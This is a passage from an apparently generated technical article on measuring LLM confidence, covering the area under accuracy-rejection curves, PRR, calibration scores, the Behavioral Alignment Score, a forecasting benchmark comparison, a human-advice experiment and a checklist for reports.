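The area under this curve depends heavily on the model's accuracy, p. Random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged, so the chance level is p. A perfect signal rejects every wrong answer before any correct one. The accuracy of the remaining answers is then p/c at any coverage c above p, and 1 below that, which gives an area of

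$$p + \int_p^1 \frac{p}{c}\,dc = p\,(1 - \ln p).$$

The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is 0.90 for a useless confidence signal on a model with 90% accuracy, but only 0.85 for a perfect signal on a model with 50% accuracy.

Some papers, including Shrivastava et al. (2023), use "AUC" for the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. A reader who mistook the 2023 paper's AUC for AUROC, which has a chance level of 0.5, would think the confidence much more informative than it was. AURC is also ambiguous. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) uses it for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better, but other papers use it for the area under a curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better.

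The **prediction rejection ratio** (PRR) rescales the area R so that random rejection gives 0 and a perfect signal, or "oracle", gives 1:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{oracle}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

A signal that tends to reject correct answers first has a negative PRR. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure because it is robust to the balance of right and wrong answers. But the rescaling fixes only the values 0 and 1, so values in between can still change with the model's accuracy. The broad signal's PRR would be 0.45 for a model with 30% accuracy and 0.59 for one with 95%, while its AUROC would stay at 0.80.

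Researchers also disagree about how much of the curve to include. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% rejection so that excessive rejection can't inflate the result, and Ielanskyi and colleagues mention earlier reports of distortions beyond that point. This choice can change which signal scores better. The two signals in the example have the following values when ties are broken at random.

| Signal | AUROC | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | PRR, whole curve | PRR, up to 50% rejection |
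|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Broad | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The narrow signal is best at picking out a small set of safe answers, and stopping at 50% leaves out most of the range where the signal helps.

AUROC and PRR usually rank confidence signals in almost the same order. Amit and colleagues found nearly perfect rank correlations between the two in their macro comparisons, and they cite earlier work reporting correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 on individual question sets. They therefore mainly report AUROC.

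This agreement makes it unlikely that switching between the two measures would turn a poor signal into a good one, but they can still rank similar signals differently. Among ten signals, a rank correlation of 0.96 is possible even if the measures disagree about which signal is best and also swap two other neighbouring pairs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), for example, a modified token-probability score had a higher PRR than the original on all ten sets of test data, while the AUROC differences were small and went in both directions. The agreement also doesn't show that either measure is right for a particular use, since both ignore the scale of the confidence and average over thresholds.

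### Using confidence as a probability

Suppose accepting a correct answer is worth 1 and accepting a wrong one costs k. If the answer has a probability c of being right, accepting it has an expected value of c − (1 − c)k, so the user should accept when

$$c \ge \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, the threshold for using an answer is 90% confidence. A user who follows this rule expects to break even on answers at exactly 90% confidence. But if only 70% of those answers are right, the user loses an average of 2 points per answer. The AUROC does not detect this miscalibration, because it would be the same if the model had stated 70% for those answers and kept the ranking of all answers unchanged.

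A **proper scoring rule** gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If a forecaster believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating anything other than 70% makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is proper, and so is the *log loss*, which is −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. ECE is not proper, because stating the same confidence for every answer can produce a perfect ECE.

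Forecasting is the clearest case of a number used as a probability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. Nel tested five models that were at the frontier in late 2025 on 300 yes-or-no questions. All the questions resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Nel prompted each model for an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that the outcome would be "yes".

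The last two columns of the table come from Nel's counts of the models' answers and stated probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | "No" answers | Stated probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |
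| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |

About 40% of the outcomes were "yes", so a forecaster who always stated 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude did better than that. The models' accuracies differed by at most five percentage points, but the worst ECE was more than three times the best. Nel concludes that accuracy and calibration are largely separate, and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

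The last two columns give reason to doubt the size of these gaps. A model that answers "no" should put the probability of "yes" below 50%, but GPT-5.2 did so for only one of its 231 "no" answers. It probably stated its confidence in its own answer instead. If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, which means it was still overconfident, but by about 15 percentage points rather than the 40 that its ECE suggests. Claude mostly followed the instruction, so part of its lead may come from reading the prompt correctly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

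A trader who treated GPT-5.2's numbers as the probability of "yes" would still have lost money, so the scores describe the numbers as the prompt defined them. Researchers should state which event a confidence refers to and check that the model's answers are consistent with it.

A calibrated model can still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration did not fix such inconsistencies. A bettor could exploit some of them with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes the model lose whatever happens. These inconsistencies matter when a system combines several of a model's probabilities in one decision.

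### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives the **Behavioral Alignment Score** (BAS) from the decision to answer or abstain. The score assumes that a user has a threshold t and accepts an answer when its confidence s is at least t. Accepting a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and accepting a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so users whom wrong answers harm more have higher thresholds.

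Different users have different thresholds, so BAS averages over all values of t from 0 to 1. A correct answer earns 1 from every user whose threshold is at most s, which adds up to s. For a wrong answer, the average is

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

A correct answer at 99% confidence therefore scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −3.6. At 99.9%, a wrong answer scores −5.9.

Wu and colleagues prove that truthful confidence maximises the expected score. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

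$$p\,s + (1-p)\bigl(s + \ln(1-s)\bigr) = s + (1-p)\ln(1-s).$$

The derivative of the expected BAS with respect to the stated confidence s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is zero only at s = p, so BAS is a proper scoring rule. Unlike log loss, BAS has no logarithmic penalty for low confidence in a correct answer, because the user only misses the benefit of accepting that answer.

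The ten answers from the beginning have a BAS of 0.155. A constant confidence of 60%, equal to their accuracy, would give 0.233, so the overconfidence lowers the score more than the ranking raises it.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on medical exam questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. Always abstaining scores 0, so on SimpleQA, users who relied on the models' stated confidence would have done worse on average than users who ignored the models.

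On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), and area under the error-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama made more errors at confidences close to 100%.

That sensitivity is also the main weakness of BAS. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would score minus infinity, so researchers have to cap the confidence, and the cap affects the result. BAS also weights every threshold equally, whereas a hospital might care only about those above 95%. Wu and colleagues allow other weights.

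The table compares the measures for a model with 70% accuracy. The "uninformative" column assumes that the model states 70% for every answer.

| Measure | Does the scale of confidence matter? | Uninformative value | Best value | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | No | 0.50 | 1 | Ordering answers for review |
| Area under accuracy-rejection curve | No | 0.70 | 0.95 | Comparing whole systems that can abstain |
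| PRR | No | 0 | 1 | Comparing signals for abstention |
| ECE | Yes | 0 | 0 | Checking stated percentages |
| Brier score | Yes | 0.21 | 0 | Scoring forecasts |
| BAS | Yes | 0.34 | 0.70 | Answering or abstaining when costs vary |

### Confidence that people see

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how the AUROC of an AI's confidence affects people's decisions about when to follow its advice. In the experiment, 110 people watched short animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. Each person then saw an AI's choice and confidence and could change their answer. The experiment used five versions of the AI, with 21 to 23 people assigned to each.

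Li and Steyvers also derive how well an ideal decision-maker would do. If the AI's accuracy is θ, the person's is h, and the AI's mean confidence for right and wrong answers differs by d standard deviations on the log-odds scale, the final accuracy is

$$h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\bigl[1 - \Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h) - \operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}.$$

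The person rejects correct advice with probability Φ(r) and wrong advice with probability Φ(r + d). The "ideal" column below applies this formula to each group's average accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AUROC of AI confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
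| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with an AI that had a higher AUROC, even though it was no more accurate. The least accurate AI, with 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99, helped people more than the versions with 66% accuracy and AUROCs of 0.89 or less.

The experiment supports AUROC as a measure for advice, but the conditions were favourable. People saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the AI's numbers meant. Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question gets no such feedback and may take "90%" literally, so calibration matters too.

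### Should calibration come first?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper from September 2026, argues that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. Its authors found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards they checked from nine recent model families, although OpenAI had reported some for GPT-4. They argue that this is easy to fix, since most benchmarks already grade each answer and researchers can obtain a confidence for it. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw. They consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful.

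The argument for measuring calibration is strongest when people or other programs use the confidence directly. For example, an agent may be designed to act without approval when its confidence is above 95%, and AUROC doesn't show how often it would be wrong. But the paper's opening example supports measuring discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It compares two models with 90% accuracy and prefers the one whose confidence is lower on its wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model may be unable to make that distinction.

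The best argument for ranking measures is that calibration is often easy to repair afterwards, while ranking isn't. Li and Steyvers make this point, and the results from Wu and colleagues illustrate it. Recalibrating Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA cut its ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. The model's accuracy was 19.4%, and assigning that confidence to every answer would have given a BAS of about 0.020. Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but the new confidences were barely more useful than the model's average accuracy.

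ECE can also improve while a model's confidence becomes worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved ECE by 61%, which they attribute to higher accuracy, but lowered AUROC by 23%. A leaderboard that reported only ECE would have shown only the improvement.

Recalibration requires graded answers that resemble those in use, and most people who talk to a chatbot see its stated confidence without any correction. Developers who show confidence to users should therefore report the calibration of the numbers users see. Researchers who compare signals for later recalibration can put AUROC first. If a leaderboard reports only one measure, the Brier score is better than ECE, because a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy gets a perfect ECE but not a perfect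 Brier score. The leaderboard should also show the Brier score that this constant confidence would get.

### What a report should contain

- The model, the confidence signal, the exact prompt, and the event that the confidence refers to.
- The questions, the accuracy, and the numbers of right and wrong answers.
- The grading method and how well it agrees with human grades.
- The AUROC with a confidence interval, counting ties as half, for each question set as well as overall.
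- For systems that abstain, the coverage and error rate at the chosen threshold, and the data used to choose it.
- For confidence used as a probability, the ECE with its bins and a proper score, before and after any recalibration.
- For PRR or similar areas, the treatment of ties and the highest rejection rate included.
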